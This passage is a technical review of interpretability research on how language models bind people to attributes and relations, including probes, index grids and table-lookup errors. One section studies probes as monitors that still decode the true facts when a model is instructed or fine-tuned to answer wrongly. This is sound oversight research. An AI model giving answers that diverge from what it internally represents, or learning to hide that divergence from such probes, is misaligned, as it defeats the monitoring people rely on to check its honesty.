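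The binding subspace is clearly necessary. When Feng and colleagues replaced it with a random 50-dimensional subspace, exact match on templates fell from 0.97 to 0.00 and the Jaccard index from 0.99 to 0.33. A readout that detects every value but assigns them all to the same person scores one third, because it gets three statements right out of nine. The Jaccard index of 0.78 on translations should therefore be compared with a floor of about 0.3, not zero.

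A subspace found by distributed alignment search did no better, with an exact match of 0.00 and a Jaccard index of 0.35 on templates. This method uses gradient descent to find directions that let an experimenter swap two people's bindings. The search also used texts about two people, but the directions it found did not generalize to other binding vectors.

### The relation is never decoded

Feng and colleagues believe the approach could scale to larger worlds if researchers learn more about how models represent meaning, including which item fills which role. Their dataset avoids that problem because each predicate has its own type of value. The probes decode who a value belongs to, but not how it relates to that person. Dai and colleagues find the same gap in earlier work on binding, which examined what entity an attribute belongs to but not what relation connects them.

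The method would therefore fail when a person has two attributes of the same type, like Jose's two cities. If Carol was born in Italy and lives in Japan, the lookup outputs both LivesIn(Carol, Italy) and LivesIn(Carol, Japan). A more accurate binding subspace or a BornIn predicate wouldn't help, because the lookup doesn't read a label for the relation.

The procedure also ignores the verb. "Carol has never lived in Italy" could yield LivesIn(Carol, Italy), as long as the country probe detects Italy and the model binds it to her. "Carol manages Samuel" would yield nothing, because the lookup compares names only with values, not with other names. If the text says that Carol and Samuel both live in Italy but mentions the country only once, the procedure assigns Italy to only one of them. The dataset doesn't include this case, because the two people in a text always have different countries,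 foods and jobs.

The readout was no less accurate when Feng and colleagues put long descriptions between a name and its country. But it depends partly on order. Exact match was only 0.44 in a test that gave the countries in the reverse order of the names.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 survey of methods for decoding what AI systems represent, praises the way the probes build statements from parts but describes the method as "highly regimented and far from open-ended". It suggests combining binding probes with sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into many separate features. Researchers would then no longer have to list every country and job in advance, but they would still need a way to decode the relation.

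### Adding a third person

Feng and colleagues tested whether the binding subspace works for more than two people, using texts with three names and three countries. They swapped the parts of two names' activations that lie in the subspace, then asked about all three people. This worked for every pair, although they had found the subspace using texts about two people. Swapping within a subspace found by distributed alignment search worked for the first and second person but not for the second and third.

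The similarity measure did worse. In a three-person example, it separated the first person's words from the others but barely distinguished the second person's from the third's. Feng and colleagues conclude that their methods may be too noisy for texts with more than two entities.

They suggest that some of the 50 directions are unrelated to binding. These don't affect the result of a swap, because exchanging information that the model ignores does not change its answer. But the similarity measure adds up all 50 directions, so irrelevant ones can hide a real difference. Weighting by S² might make this worse. If the second and third person differ mainly along a direction whose singular value is a third of the largest, that direction gets only a ninth of the largest weight. A successful swap therefore shows that the subspace contains the binding information, but not that a simple comparison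 can extract it.

### Correct readouts and wrong answers

The probes are most useful for monitoring if they stay accurate when the model answers incorrectly. Feng and colleagues put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before each text. The model's exact-match score on direct questions about the stories fell from 0.93 to 0.04, while the probes' score stayed at 0.55. This test is fairly easy for the probes, because a model probably has to work out the right answer before it can give the opposite.

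They also fine-tuned the model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts. It then got none of the facts right when asked, but the probes still had a Jaccard index of 0.68. The fine-tuning did lower the probes' exact match from 0.26 to 0.09.

In a third test, each text specified the genders of two people with stereotypically male or female jobs. Feng and colleagues compared the model's answers with the binding similarity between the job word and the gender words. The answers and the similarity measure were both less accurate when the text contradicted the stereotype, but the similarity measure was less biased. Feng and colleagues infer that stereotypes influence how the model binds a gender to a job as well as how it answers questions.

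In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) studied errors that they had not induced. They gave 16 models lists of eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. They trained a probe to decode the right action word from the activations at the end of the question, and tested it on the trials that the model got wrong. Across the 14 models that made enough errors to measure, the probe's accuracy was on average 19.6 percentage points above the 12.5 percent expected from guessing among the eight action words.

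When the researchers kept the list the same and asked about a different noun, the probe's output usually changed accordingly in the stronger models, so it was not just picking up a recent or prominent word. In a separate test on eight models, they shifted the activations towards the word the probe had decoded whenever that word differed from the model's answer. Accuracy rose on all eight, by 16.8 percentage points on average. The gains ranged from 43 points for Pythia-1.4B, a small model from 2023, to less than one point for Qwen2.5-14B, which already answered 89 percent correctly. The shift also turned some correct answers into wrong ones. On trials where a later instruction had replaced the original pairing, the probe did little better than guessing.

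Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, explain that a model can answer wrongly even when its output scores contain the information needed to answer correctly. A probe that is right when the model is wrong therefore doesn't show that the model lost the information before its output. Suppose a model always gives option A a score of 0, and gives option B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when B is wrong. The model picks A every time because A always has the highest score, but the right answer can still be worked out from B's score.

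To check for this, they trained one probe on the final activations of Pythia-1.4B and another on its scores for the 25 candidate words. On 193 wrong answers from the fully trained model, the first probe was right 14 percent of the time and the second 18 percent. They found no sign that the activations contained more information than the scores, but they had so few training examples that they could have missed a difference. In the same study, when gpt-oss-20B, a larger open model, answered wrongly, a probe was right 73 percent of the time, but this figure does not show where the model's computation went wrong either.

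These newer probes also do less than propositional probes, because they decode the answer to one question, after the model has processed it, in texts where every noun has a single attribute. A probe that reads each fact where the text states it faces a further difficulty, because Bogdan and Lindsey found that a model copies information about one entity onto the words for the next. A linear probe can decode answers from these copies, but the model does not use them to answer direct factual questions.

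### Readouts that decode relations and roles

The polar probe in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) decodes the relation between entities. It maps each entity's activation to a point in a smaller space. The distance between two points indicates whether the entities are related, and the direction from one to the other indicates how. In one example, the pilot follows the teacher and the teacher helps the farmer. "Follows" and "helps" get different directions, although both relations hold between people, so the probe can distinguish cases that propositional probes cannot.

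Diego-Simón and colleagues tested the probe on number comparisons, spatial layouts, social interactions, family trees and metro maps. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1-8B, the probe's distances had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the true structure, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the type of relation, the correlation was between 0.5 and 0.7. Scores fell as texts described more entities. For social interactions and metro maps, adding two entities cut the score for relation type by more than half. Unfamiliar names for the entities lowered scores more than unfamiliar wordings of the relations did. Moving activations along a relation's direction changed the probability of a correct answer, which is some evidence that the model uses these directions.

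A polar probe could separate Carol's birthplace from her home, but it has trouble with crossed facts. Suppose Carol was born in Italy and lives in Japan, while Samuel was born in Japan and lives in Italy. Let b be the direction for "born in" and l the direction for "lives in". With positive numbers p, q, r and s for the distances, the points would have to satisfy:

Italy − Carol = p b and Japan − Carol = q l

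Japan − Samuel = r b and Italy − Samuel = s l

The first line gives Japan − Italy = q l − p b, and the second gives Japan − Italy = r b − s l. Together they give (q + s) l = (p + r) b, so the two relations must share one direction. No arrangement of the points can represent all four facts exactly. Diego-Simón and colleagues acknowledge that some structures do not fit into a flat space, and included only social interactions that do. The problem arises because the probe uses one point per entity. A model can avoid it by keeping separate activations for the two mentions of Italy.

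*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) takes a different approach to roles, based on tensor products. It fits one structure to a model's activations on sentences with a subject, a verb and an object, then derives a subject probe and an object probe from that structure. The probes use the same word vectors and differ only in the role they extract. They were about as accurate as probes trained separately for each role. For facts about people, the same approach might use a probe for each role instead of a probe for each type of value.

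However, high accuracy on roles can depend on familiar words. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, used sentences such as ones where a doctor treats a nurse or a nurse treats a doctor. In three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, probes on the full residual stream identified who did what to whom with about 98 percent accuracy. When a probe was trained on two pairs of nouns and tested on a third, accuracy at the end of the sentence fell to 28 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. They attribute the below-chance result to the way they set up the test. Even so, the 98 percent accuracy does not establish that the probes found a general representation of roles.

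Dawlah and colleagues mainly wanted to test the J-lens, a recent method that translates activations into a list of words. Probes identified roles with only 57 to 59 percent accuracy from the part of the activations that the J-lens reads, slightly worse than from a random part of the same size. A monitor that relies on such a list could detect that a text involves a doctor, a nurse and treatment, but not who treated whom.

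*Activation Oracles* (2025) replaces fixed predicates with questions in ordinary language. It trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. One could ask such an oracle where Carol was born and where she lives, without building a probe for either relation. But the oracle is also a language model, so a wrong answer could mean that the oracle confused the two countries, not the model under study.

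## Several relations per entity as a grid of indices

Dai and colleagues propose that models tell Jose's birthplace from his home by numbering the relations as well as the entities. In their account, the activation at each value carries two indices, one for the entity and one for the relation. They call this a cell-based binding representation, because each pair of indices corresponds to one cell of a grid. Their example has two people:

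| | Relation 1: born in | Relation 2: lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1: Sean | Phoenix | Perm |
| Entity 2: Jose | Austin | Berlin |

For a question about where Jose lives, entity index 2 narrows the answer to Austin or Berlin, and relation index 2 then leaves only Berlin. The indices follow the order in which the text introduces entities and relations. Birthplace comes first for Sean, so it has index 1, and it keeps that index for Jose even if the text mentions Jose's home before his birthplace.

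A grid also needs fewer labels than combination IDs do: seven instead of twelve for three entities and four relations.

### Finding the grid in activations

Dai and colleagues tested this in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using texts about three entities with four relations each. The texts cover five domains, in which the values are countries, cities, jobs, people or everyday objects. One text gives the countries of manufacture, design, export and prohibition for a boot, a radio and a chair, and all twelve countries are different. They used GPT-4o-mini to turn the facts into short stories, 1,000 for each domain.

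To find the indices, Dai and colleagues used partial least squares, a regression method that searches for a few directions along which the activations vary together with the quantities being predicted. They used it to predict the pair of indices from the activation at each value, a vector of 4,096 numbers. For "Berlin" in the example, the pair is (2, 2). The method yields a matrix W that maps an activation h to a short vector Wh, from which a linear formula predicts both indices.

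Dai and colleagues scored the predictions with R², the share of the variation in the indices that the predictions account for. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and always predicting the average gives 0. Scores were highest in the middle layers, roughly 10 to 20, so most of the experiments use layer 15. The scores came close to 1 with few directions and improved little beyond two to five. When they plotted the activations along the two main directions, the points formed a rough grid, with entities along one axis and relations along the other.

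This fit alone is weak evidence for two indices. If a text describes its entities one after another and always lists the relations in the same order, a value's position in the text determines both indices. The seventh value, for instance, always belongs to entity 2 and relation 3. A linear formula based only on a value's position, from 1 to 12, would account for 90 percent of the variation in the entity index but only 10 percent in the relation index, so the relation index is the harder test.

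Dai and colleagues also replaced the indices 1, 2, 3 and 4 with other rising sequences, such as 1, 3, 9 and 27 or 1, 5, 30 and 100. The method predicted these sequences almost as well as the original, and they conclude that the activations encode the order of the cells rather than exact numbers. But with three or more directions, a linear formula can fit almost any four numbers to four well-separated clusters. A scrambled sequence such as 1, 4, 2, 3 would be a better test of whether order matters.

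### Asking without naming the relation

To test whether the models use the indices, Dai and colleagues changed them and observed the answers. They avoided direct questions about where Jose lives, because a model could answer those by matching words, without using a relation index. The text says that Jose "is now living in Berlin", so a prompt ending with "Jose is now living in" repeats the words before the answer. Some attention heads, known as induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current words and copy what followed.

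Their one-shot query gives an example instead of naming the relation: "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The model has to work out that Perm is Sean's home and then find Jose's. Dai and colleagues suggest that the model copies the relation index from "Perm" and the entity index from "Jose", combines them at the last word of the query, and searches the text for the value with both indices.

This design does not test ordinary questions. A model might use the grid when a query gives only an example, but rely on matching words when the question names the relation.

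### Moving values across the grid

In one experiment, Dai and colleagues moved the activation at a value towards 10,000 points spread across the plane of the two main directions:

h* = h + αWᵀ(p − Wh)

Here p is the target point, Wh is the value's current location in the plane, and α sets the size of the move. At each step they recorded the value's logit, the score the model gives it as an answer. The logit was highest near the centre of the value's own cell and fell smoothly with distance from it. Some cells did not appear in the plots, such as the one for entity 3 and relation 1 in Qwen3-8B's texts about people. Dai and colleagues attribute this mainly to the plots having only two dimensions, where the curves for neighbouring values overlap.

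Next they added a multiple of each value's coordinates to the activations, along the directions they had found. Accuracy dropped sharply as the multiple grew, while adding the same coordinates along random directions had little or no effect. This control rules out general damage from a change of that size, but it does not show that the directions carry only binding information, because most random directions probably matter little for any one task.

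Steering a single index is a more specific test, because the grid predicts which wrong answer should become more likely. In one text, a table comes from Australia, and a brush comes from China but was designed in France. Given the example of the table and Australia, the model should answer "China" for the brush. Dai and colleagues estimated the average difference between activations with relation index 1 and relation index 2, and added it to the activation for "Australia" in the query. The answer then shifted towards "France", the country of design.

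In all five domains and both models, this kind of steering lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the predicted one. Changing the entity index at the queried entity, or either index at the last word of the query, also worked. These results support the proposed search, but they are average changes in score and don't show how often the model's answer changes.

Dai and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. They used a second text that swapped each person's two cities, so that Sean came from Perm and Jose from Berlin. The query and the correct answer, "Berlin", stayed the same, but the answer now had relation index 1. They copied the output of one head at a time from this text into the original run and measured the effect on the score of "Berlin". A small group of heads, mostly in the middle layers, had the largest effect. Replacing those heads'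 outputs with their averages reduced accuracy far more than doing the same to random heads.

### Shuffled and missing attributes

If the relation index belongs to the relation, it should stay the same when the order of mention changes. In one of the original texts, Eric comes from Portland, lives in Boston, loves Dallas and dislikes Chicago. The shuffled version mentions Dallas first, then Boston, Portland and Chicago. Another version leaves out Boston and Chicago. Dai and colleagues made such changes only for the second and third people described, so that the first person's description still introduced the relations in the usual order.

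A matrix W trained on the original texts predicted the indices in the changed texts with an R² of around 0.8, and the reverse also worked. For comparison, suppose a decoder has learned only to count values, and so assigns the sixth value to entity 2 and relation 2. The table shows how it would score if the second and third person's cities changed in the same way as Eric's in the example:

| Change to the text | R², entity index | R², relation index | Average |
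|---|---|---|---|
| Two cities swap places | 1.00 | −0.07 | 0.47 |
| Two cities missing | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

If the published score is a simple average over the two indices, the matrix scored much higher than is possible by counting. Steering also had the same effect on the shuffled and shortened texts as on the originals.

The grid persisted when stories moved back and forth between entities, for example by stating where three objects come from before describing the first one's design. Dai and colleagues also built 13 patterns in which each entity has only some of the relations. In one, the first person has a birthplace and a home, the second has a city they love and one they dislike, and the third has a birthplace and a city they dislike. R² was around 0.95 for all patterns.

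The simplest patterns add little to this evidence because they contain only four values, each with a different relation, so the relation index alone identifies the value. In the simplest pattern, this index also equals the value's position in the text. Matrices trained on these patterns transferred poorly to complex ones, as expected if training never required separating the two indices. Transfer among the more complex patterns worked well.

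### Transfer to other domains and to real text

Dai and colleagues trained a separate matrix for each domain. If models used one universal grid, the matrix for cities should also decode the indices of jobs or countries, but it does so only partly. In a shorter version of the paper, they report R² scores typically between 0.45 and 0.8 when a matrix from one domain is applied to another. A decoder that always identified the right entity but had no information about the relation would average 0.5, so only the higher scores suggest that the relation index transfers.

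Scores improved when they first shifted the activations by a translation vector. They take this as evidence that the grid has a consistent structure across domains but lies in a different place in each. They argue that an activation combines an index with information about the subject of the text, and that W captures some of both. The translation would then cancel the difference in subject and leave the index intact.

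However, they computed a separate translation for every cell:

Δ(cell) = mean activation for that cell in domain 1 − mean activation for the same cell in domain 2

Choosing the right vector therefore requires knowing the indices the method is supposed to decode. Adding it also makes the average activation of each cell in domain 2 equal to that of its counterpart in domain 1, which would raise the scores even if the two grids had nothing in common. To check how much information about the indices the vectors contain, Dai and colleagues decoded from the vectors alone. For some pairs of domains, this worked better than decoding from the untranslated activations, and they accept that the vectors may contain such information. Using a single vector for each pair of domains would have been a fairer test.

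They also tried real text from Re-DocRED, a collection of documents with annotated relations. One document describes a politician born in 1956 who is American, a Republican and a member of the West Virginia Senate. They trained a matrix on one set of documents and tested it on another. R² was higher for the 50 test documents that most resembled the training texts than for the 50 that resembled them least. But the values in these documents differ in type, so if biographies usually begin with a date of birth, a decoder can guess from the word "1956" itself that its relation index is 1. This makes the result weaker evidence for a relation index than the results on synthetic texts, where the values of each domain share a type.

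### Comparison with the Hessian readout

Dai and colleagues compared their method with the Hessian-based similarity measure that propositional probes use for binding. They used the same model, Tulu-2-13B, and the same gender-bias test. In one text, a nurse lives in Singapore and a CEO in Canada, the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. The task is to work out from the activations that "female" belongs to the CEO. The scores for the other two methods are estimates from a bar chart:

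| Method | Text follows the stereotype | Text contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Hessian readout | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Entity index | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The entity index was almost as accurate when the text contradicted the stereotype as when it agreed. But it had an advantage over the Hessian method, because Dai and colleagues trained the matrix on labelled texts with the same template and different words. The Hessian method found its subspace from names and countries, without labelled examples of the gender task. The comparison also does not test the relation index, because the decoder only had to choose between two entities.

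### Order, position or meaning

Like ordering IDs, the relation indices don't only track token position, because a value in the shuffled stories kept its index when its place in the list changed. But the shuffled stories don't show whether the model numbers the relations or represents their meaning. In Dai and colleagues' example stories about cities, relation 1 is always birthplace, relation 2 the home, relation 3 a loved city and relation 4 a disliked one. A decoder that detected birthplaces would therefore predict index 1 correctly wherever the text mentioned them. Transfer between domains could separate the two explanations, because relation 1 is birthplace for people but manufacture for products. However, the meanings also overlap across domains, since relation 4 is a disliked city in one, a disliked job in another and a ban in a third.

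Another experiment suggests that meaning does play a part. Dai and colleagues wrote texts in which some of the four relations are nearly synonymous. In one, Bob works as a coach and serves as an editor, but hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. They used the matrix from the main experiments to map the four jobs into the subspace and compared their directions. The directions for coach and editor were similar, as were those for guard and student, and the two pairs were further apart. When only the first job was one that Bob liked, the other three formed a group. The pattern was much less clear with a random projection.

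If the subspace encoded only order, the liked and disliked jobs would not form groups that change with the wording. In the main texts about jobs, relation 1 is always a current job and relation 4 is always a disliked job. A decoder trained on them may therefore place both of Bob's disliked jobs near index 4, although one of them is third in the text. The second index would then be at least partly a label for what the relation means, like the label r(lives in) that could separate Jose's two cities. To test whether the index follows order or meaning, one could introduce the home before the birthplace in half the texts and check which of the two has index 1.

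*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) gives order a larger role. It measured and edited the activations that a question produces just before the model answers, and concluded that models address facts by order of mention. The same addresses work across different texts. In a story with a fixed order, the two accounts are hard to tell apart, because the seventh fact is also the one for entity 2 and relation 3. When facts are missing or out of order, the accounts differ, and the R² of around 0.8 in those cases favours two indices over a simple count. The two studies also examine different activations, so a model could store values by entity and relation as it reads a text and still use order to retrieve them.

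### Whether similar relations cause confusion

If the labels for two relations lie close together, a model might confuse their values, as Feng and Steinhardt found for entities with nearly identical binding IDs. If so, when a model is asked what Bob serves as and answers wrongly, it should say "coach" more often than "guard".

The similarity experiment does not test this prediction, because it compares activations, not answers. Two values can point in similar directions within a small subspace and still differ enough elsewhere for the model to separate them. A direct question also names the relation, which gives the model another way to find the right value. The experiment that moved activations across the plane offers some indirect support for the prediction. As an activation moved along one index, one value's score fell while its neighbour's rose, so a small error in an index should favour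 a neighbouring cell.

A grid should also affect which errors are common. With three entities and four relations, each value shares its entity with three others, its relation with two, and neither with the remaining six. If wrong answers were chosen at random from the other values, five in eleven would have the right entity or the right relation. The share should be higher for a model that finds values by two separate indices, because getting only one index wrong still leads to a value in the right row or column. *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (Ma, Chithanar and colleagues, 2026) reports errors of this kind in table lookups.

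Small transformers make a similar mistake with facts stored in their weights. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained models on 16 relations and examined the errors of those too small to learn every fact. At three of the sizes tested, 84 to 89 percent of errors matched patterns the study had predicted. Almost all of these errors gave the right subject's value for a different relation. These models learned the facts in training rather than binding them while reading, so this is only a parallel, but it shows that a network can identify an entity correctly and still fail to separate its relations.

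Crowding may depend on the order of facts as well as their meaning. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* found that the addresses of later facts lie closer together than those of earlier ones. If this closeness makes a model confuse facts, errors should become more frequent towards the end of a long list, even when the relations have nothing in common.

### Where the indices come from

Dai and colleagues used synthetic stories, with wording that GPT-4o-mini made more natural, and they say they do not know how far the grid extends to ordinary human writing. Models may also combine the grid with other mechanisms, such as word matching. The experiments identified some heads that help retrieve a value, but not the computation that creates the indices. It is also unclear what determines which people in a text get an index when only some of them take part in the relevant relations.

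The grid also assumes that an item is either an entity or a value. In one of the texts about people, Gary is married to Kim, so Kim is a value with Gary's entity index and the relation index for spouses. If the next sentence named Kim's employer, Kim would need her own entity index, and the model would have to connect it with the earlier mention. Dai and colleagues leave open how models assign indices when an item changes role.

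## Attribute confusion when models look up values in tables

A table usually has a row for each entity and a column for each attribute. If every value occurs only once, researchers can trace a model's wrong answer to the cell it came from. A value from the wrong row belongs to another entity, and a value from the wrong column belongs to another attribute, even if the entity is right.

Tables also lack the words that show which relation a value belongs to in ordinary sentences. In the stories Dai and colleagues used to find their grid of entity and relation indices, words such as "living in" come just before the city. In a plain table, the heading "lives in" appears once, and only position connects it to most of its values.

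### One table written in two ways

| Name | Born in | Lives in | Works in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Laos | Peru | Chile |
| Bob | Italy | Japan | Kenya |
| Carol | Ghana | Nepal | Spain |

A language model receives a table as a sequence of tokens, so someone has to choose an order, or serialization. The row-major form goes row by row:

- name, born in, lives in, works in
- Ann, Laos, Peru, Chile
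- Bob, Italy, Japan, Kenya
- Carol, Ghana, Nepal, Spain

The column-major form goes column by column, here with each heading beside its values:

- name: Ann, Bob, Carol
- born in: Laos, Italy, Ghana
- lives in: Peru, Japan, Nepal
- works in: Chile, Kenya, Spain

Suppose the question is where Bob lives. In the row-major form, "Bob" and "Japan" are on the same line, but the model has to match "lives in", the third heading, with "Japan", the third item on its line. If it gets this wrong, it will answer "Italy" or "Kenya", which are other facts about Bob. In the column-major form, "lives in" and "Japan" are together, but the model has to match "Bob", second in the list of names, with "Japan", second in the list of homes. A mistake here gives "Peru" or "Nepal", where other people live.

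The model therefore has to choose among as many positions as there are columns when the table is in row-major form, and among as many as there are rows when it is in column-major form.

### Errors that follow the format

Ma and colleagues tested this with synthetic tables of 256 cells in five shapes, from 64 rows and 4 columns to 4 rows and 64 columns. Each question gives a value in one column and asks for the value in another column of the same row. The answers are six-digit numbers, so their type does not reveal the column. There were 300 tables of each shape, and every model saw each of them in both formats. The table shows column-major accuracy minus row-major accuracy, in percentage points:

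| Model | 64 rows, 4 columns | 16 rows, 16 columns | 4 rows, 64 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | −42.3 | −1.3 | +39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −51.7 | −6.0 | +35.0 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | −54.0 | +17.7 | +59.0 |

The row-major form was far better for tall tables and the column-major form for wide ones. Both forms contain the same cells and come with the same question, so width alone does not make a table hard to read.

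Even in the better format, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B answered fewer than half the questions about the most extreme shapes correctly. On the tallest tables it scored 49.0 percent in the row-major form and 6.7 percent in the column-major form. On the widest it scored 2.7 and 42.0 percent. The sources of its answers explain the two low scores:

| Table and format | Right cell | Right row | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
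| 4 rows, 64 columns, row-major | 2.7% | 69.0% | 4.0% |
| 64 rows, 4 columns, column-major | 6.7% | 7.0% | 77.0% |

A cell chosen at random would match the target's position along the shorter dimension 25 percent of the time and along the longer one 1.6 percent. So on wide row-major tables, the model usually found the right record but chose among its fields almost at random. If it had chosen the row and column independently, it would have picked the right cell in 2.8 percent of cases (0.69 × 0.04), very close to the actual figure. Only eight answers were fully correct, so the comparison is rough, but finding the row does not seem to have helped the model find the column.

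Ma and colleagues call the pattern relational locality, meaning that models recover a relation more reliably when the text keeps its parts together. A further experiment with 16 table shapes fits this. In the row-major form, doubling the number of columns multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.41, while doubling the number of rows multiplied them by 0.80. In the column-major form, the figures were 0.71 for columns and 0.41 for rows. Average accuracy in the column-major form was 36.4 percent when the headings were next to their values, but 6.0 percent when the text listed all the headings at the start, because the model then has to use position to find both the row and the column.

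### The right row and the wrong column in ExBind

*ExBind* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a model can identify the right element of a table, diagram or web page so that a program could edit it. In the table tasks, vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, receive the HTML source of a table and a list of cell identifiers to choose from. One task is to select the cell containing the status of the project owned by Team B.

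Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 63 of 120 such tasks right. In all 57 errors, it picked a cell in the right row but the wrong column. The newer Qwen3-VL-4B made no errors. LLaVA-Phi-3-mini got 46 right, gave no usable identifier in 53 cases, and picked a cell in the right row but the wrong column in the other 21.

The order of the list of identifiers also affected the small Qwen model's answers, so poor column binding may not fully explain its errors. The model was right 86 percent of the time when the correct cell came first in the list and 22 percent when it came ninth. Wang, Cheng and colleagues shuffled the list in three different ways. Across the four orders, the model's score varied between 68 and 77, and 76 of the 120 tasks changed between right and wrong, but every error was still in the right row.

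Miscounting columns does not explain all of these errors well. When the researchers wrote the column's name beside each identifier, so the model no longer needed to count, the score rose only to 71. With this change, 15 tasks improved and 7 got worse. In their example of an error, the model chose the cell for the project's owner, which contains the words "Team B" from the question. A model that only matches words would make this error without representing columns at all.

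### When the model locates the cell

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Language Models Understand Tables?*, studied the internals of five open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their tables had 4 to 20 rows and columns and were written row by row in Markdown, with a vertical bar between cells. The main model, Qwen3-4B, answered 90 percent of the questions correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 70 percent correctly.

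Researchers ran Qwen3-4B on two questions about the same table and copied activations from one run to the other, layer by layer. Up to layer 16, copying activations at the row and column names in the question had the most effect. In layers 17 to 23, copying them at the target cell mattered most. From layer 24, changing activations in the table or the question had little effect, because the model had already moved the value to the end of the text, where it produces the answer.

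Some attention heads link the row's name in the question to the same name in the table. Switching off the 20 strongest cut accuracy from 94.4 to 5.2 percent. Switching off the 20 heads that do the same for column names lowered accuracy by only 6.6 points, less than the 13.8-point drop from switching off random heads. The model thus finds the row by matching names, but must find the column in some other way.

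Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model counts the vertical bars that separate cells. A probe could read the column number at the bars from early layers on, but at the cells it needed about 15 layers. The researchers also took the 20 attention heads whose activity best reflected the column number at the bars, and copied their outputs between versions of a table with columns swapped. This produced 96 percent of the full change in the model's preference between the two answers, compared with 2.5 percent for heads chosen by their activity at the cells.

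The researchers could also move the model's choice across columns by adding a vector to the activations at a column heading, much as steps along the ordering direction moved answers from box to box in earlier work. A vector for moving four columns to the right had the full effect, but a vector for moving one column had only about a fifth of the full effect. The evidence that the model spaces column numbers evenly is therefore weaker than the evidence that it has some direction for column order.

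The probe for rows was less accurate than the one for columns, with an R² of 0.81 compared with 0.95 at layer 17. Part of the gap may come from the method. The probes predict a cell's position as a fraction of the table's size, and the text before a cell shows how many columns the table has but not how many rows will follow.

Llama models seem to locate cells at a different place in the text. Copying activations within the table had almost no effect on these models, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models search the table directly from the last word of the prompt. They put this search at layers 13 to 15 out of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used questions from public datasets and found a similar range, with the same model's attention most concentrated on relevant cells in layers 10 to 15.

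Wang, Qin and colleagues checked, on 200 lookup questions, whether the correct cell was among the 20 that received the most attention in those layers. The correct cell was outside the top 20 in 53 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers and 74 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's. In the remaining errors, the model attended to the correct cell but still gave another answer, although the top 20 is a lenient cutoff for a small table.

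Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found related signals in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some of the model's internal features activate at the vertical bars of one particular row or column. The researchers did not intervene on these features, so it is still unclear whether the model uses them for lookup.

### Miscounting or failed binding

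When a model gives a value from the wrong column of a row-major table, it is hard to tell whether the error comes from binding or counting, because only a value's place in its line indicates which column it belongs to. The model has to count to give the cell a column label, then match that label to the heading's label. It could miscount and label the cell wrongly, or label it correctly and pick the wrong cell when it answers.

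When Zhang and colleagues added extra bars to the target row before the target cell, accuracy fell from 72.6 to 26.2 percent. Adding the same number of tokens of random characters reduced it only to 66.5 percent, and adding bars after the target reduced it only to 68.8 percent. This is good evidence that the model relies on bars rather than distance, but it doesn't show that the model is making a mistake. An extra bar before "Japan" in Bob's row creates an empty cell and moves "Japan" under "works in", so a program that parsed the table correctly would also stop returning "Japan".

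The distance between the chosen column and the right one would be more informative. A model that miscounts should mostly choose neighbouring columns, and should make more errors towards the end of a long row. Failure to match labels could lead to any column in the row, or to one with a similar heading. Ma and colleagues score only whether the row and column are right, so their results don't show this distance. Zhang and colleagues' probes offer some support for miscounting, because the row and column numbers they decode are further from the true values when those values are higher.

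Researchers could also write the heading beside every value, which removes the need to count. Ma and colleagues used a similar format outside tables, giving Qwen2.5-Coder-3B a list of records such as "Red=apple" and "Blue=apple" and asking which value two groups share. With 16 values per group, accuracy was 33 percent when each group's records were together and 11 percent when the groups alternated. Counting cannot explain this drop, since every record has its own label. Keeping related items close seems to help for other reasons too, although comparing two lists is harder than looking up one cell.

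*NeedleInATable* (2025) includes some questions that identify a cell by its row and column heading, and others that identify it by its numbered position in a row. If a model fails at the same positions in both kinds of question, it is probably miscounting. If it can find the fifth cell but not the cell under the fifth heading, it is failing to connect the heading to its position.

Another test would be to change the model. *2D-TPE* (2024) modifies position encoding so that each attention head can follow a table either by row or by column. If wrong-column errors disappeared once a model had direct access to column order, counting columns would be the main obstacle. It would take less compute to decode the column number at the correct cell on questions the model gets wrong. This would show whether the column number was already wrong before the model began to answer.

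The evidence so far suggests that the Qwen models find rows by name and columns by counting, which would explain why the errors Ma and colleagues found in row-major tables come from the right row but the wrong column. Nobody has done the same internal analysis on column-major tables.

### Commercial models

Most of these results come from small open models, and the ExBind scores show that an error can disappear from one model generation to the next. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), a language model could find and copy the right column among as many as 60 others with almost no errors. That task was easier in one respect, because the prompt included many example rows showing which column held the answer.

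*TABVERSE* (2026) tests models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In many of the lookup errors, the model picks a value from the right column but the wrong row, the opposite of what Ma and colleagues found for row-major text. This is likely because a column in a real table usually holds one type of value, such as years or names, so the type of the answer identifies the column. The error summary pools all the systems, so it does not show how often the strongest ones make this mistake.

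*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) tested three commercial models that were current in mid-2026 on Excel files:

| Model | Formal tables | Cell ranges that only look like tables |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 58% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 86% | 55% |
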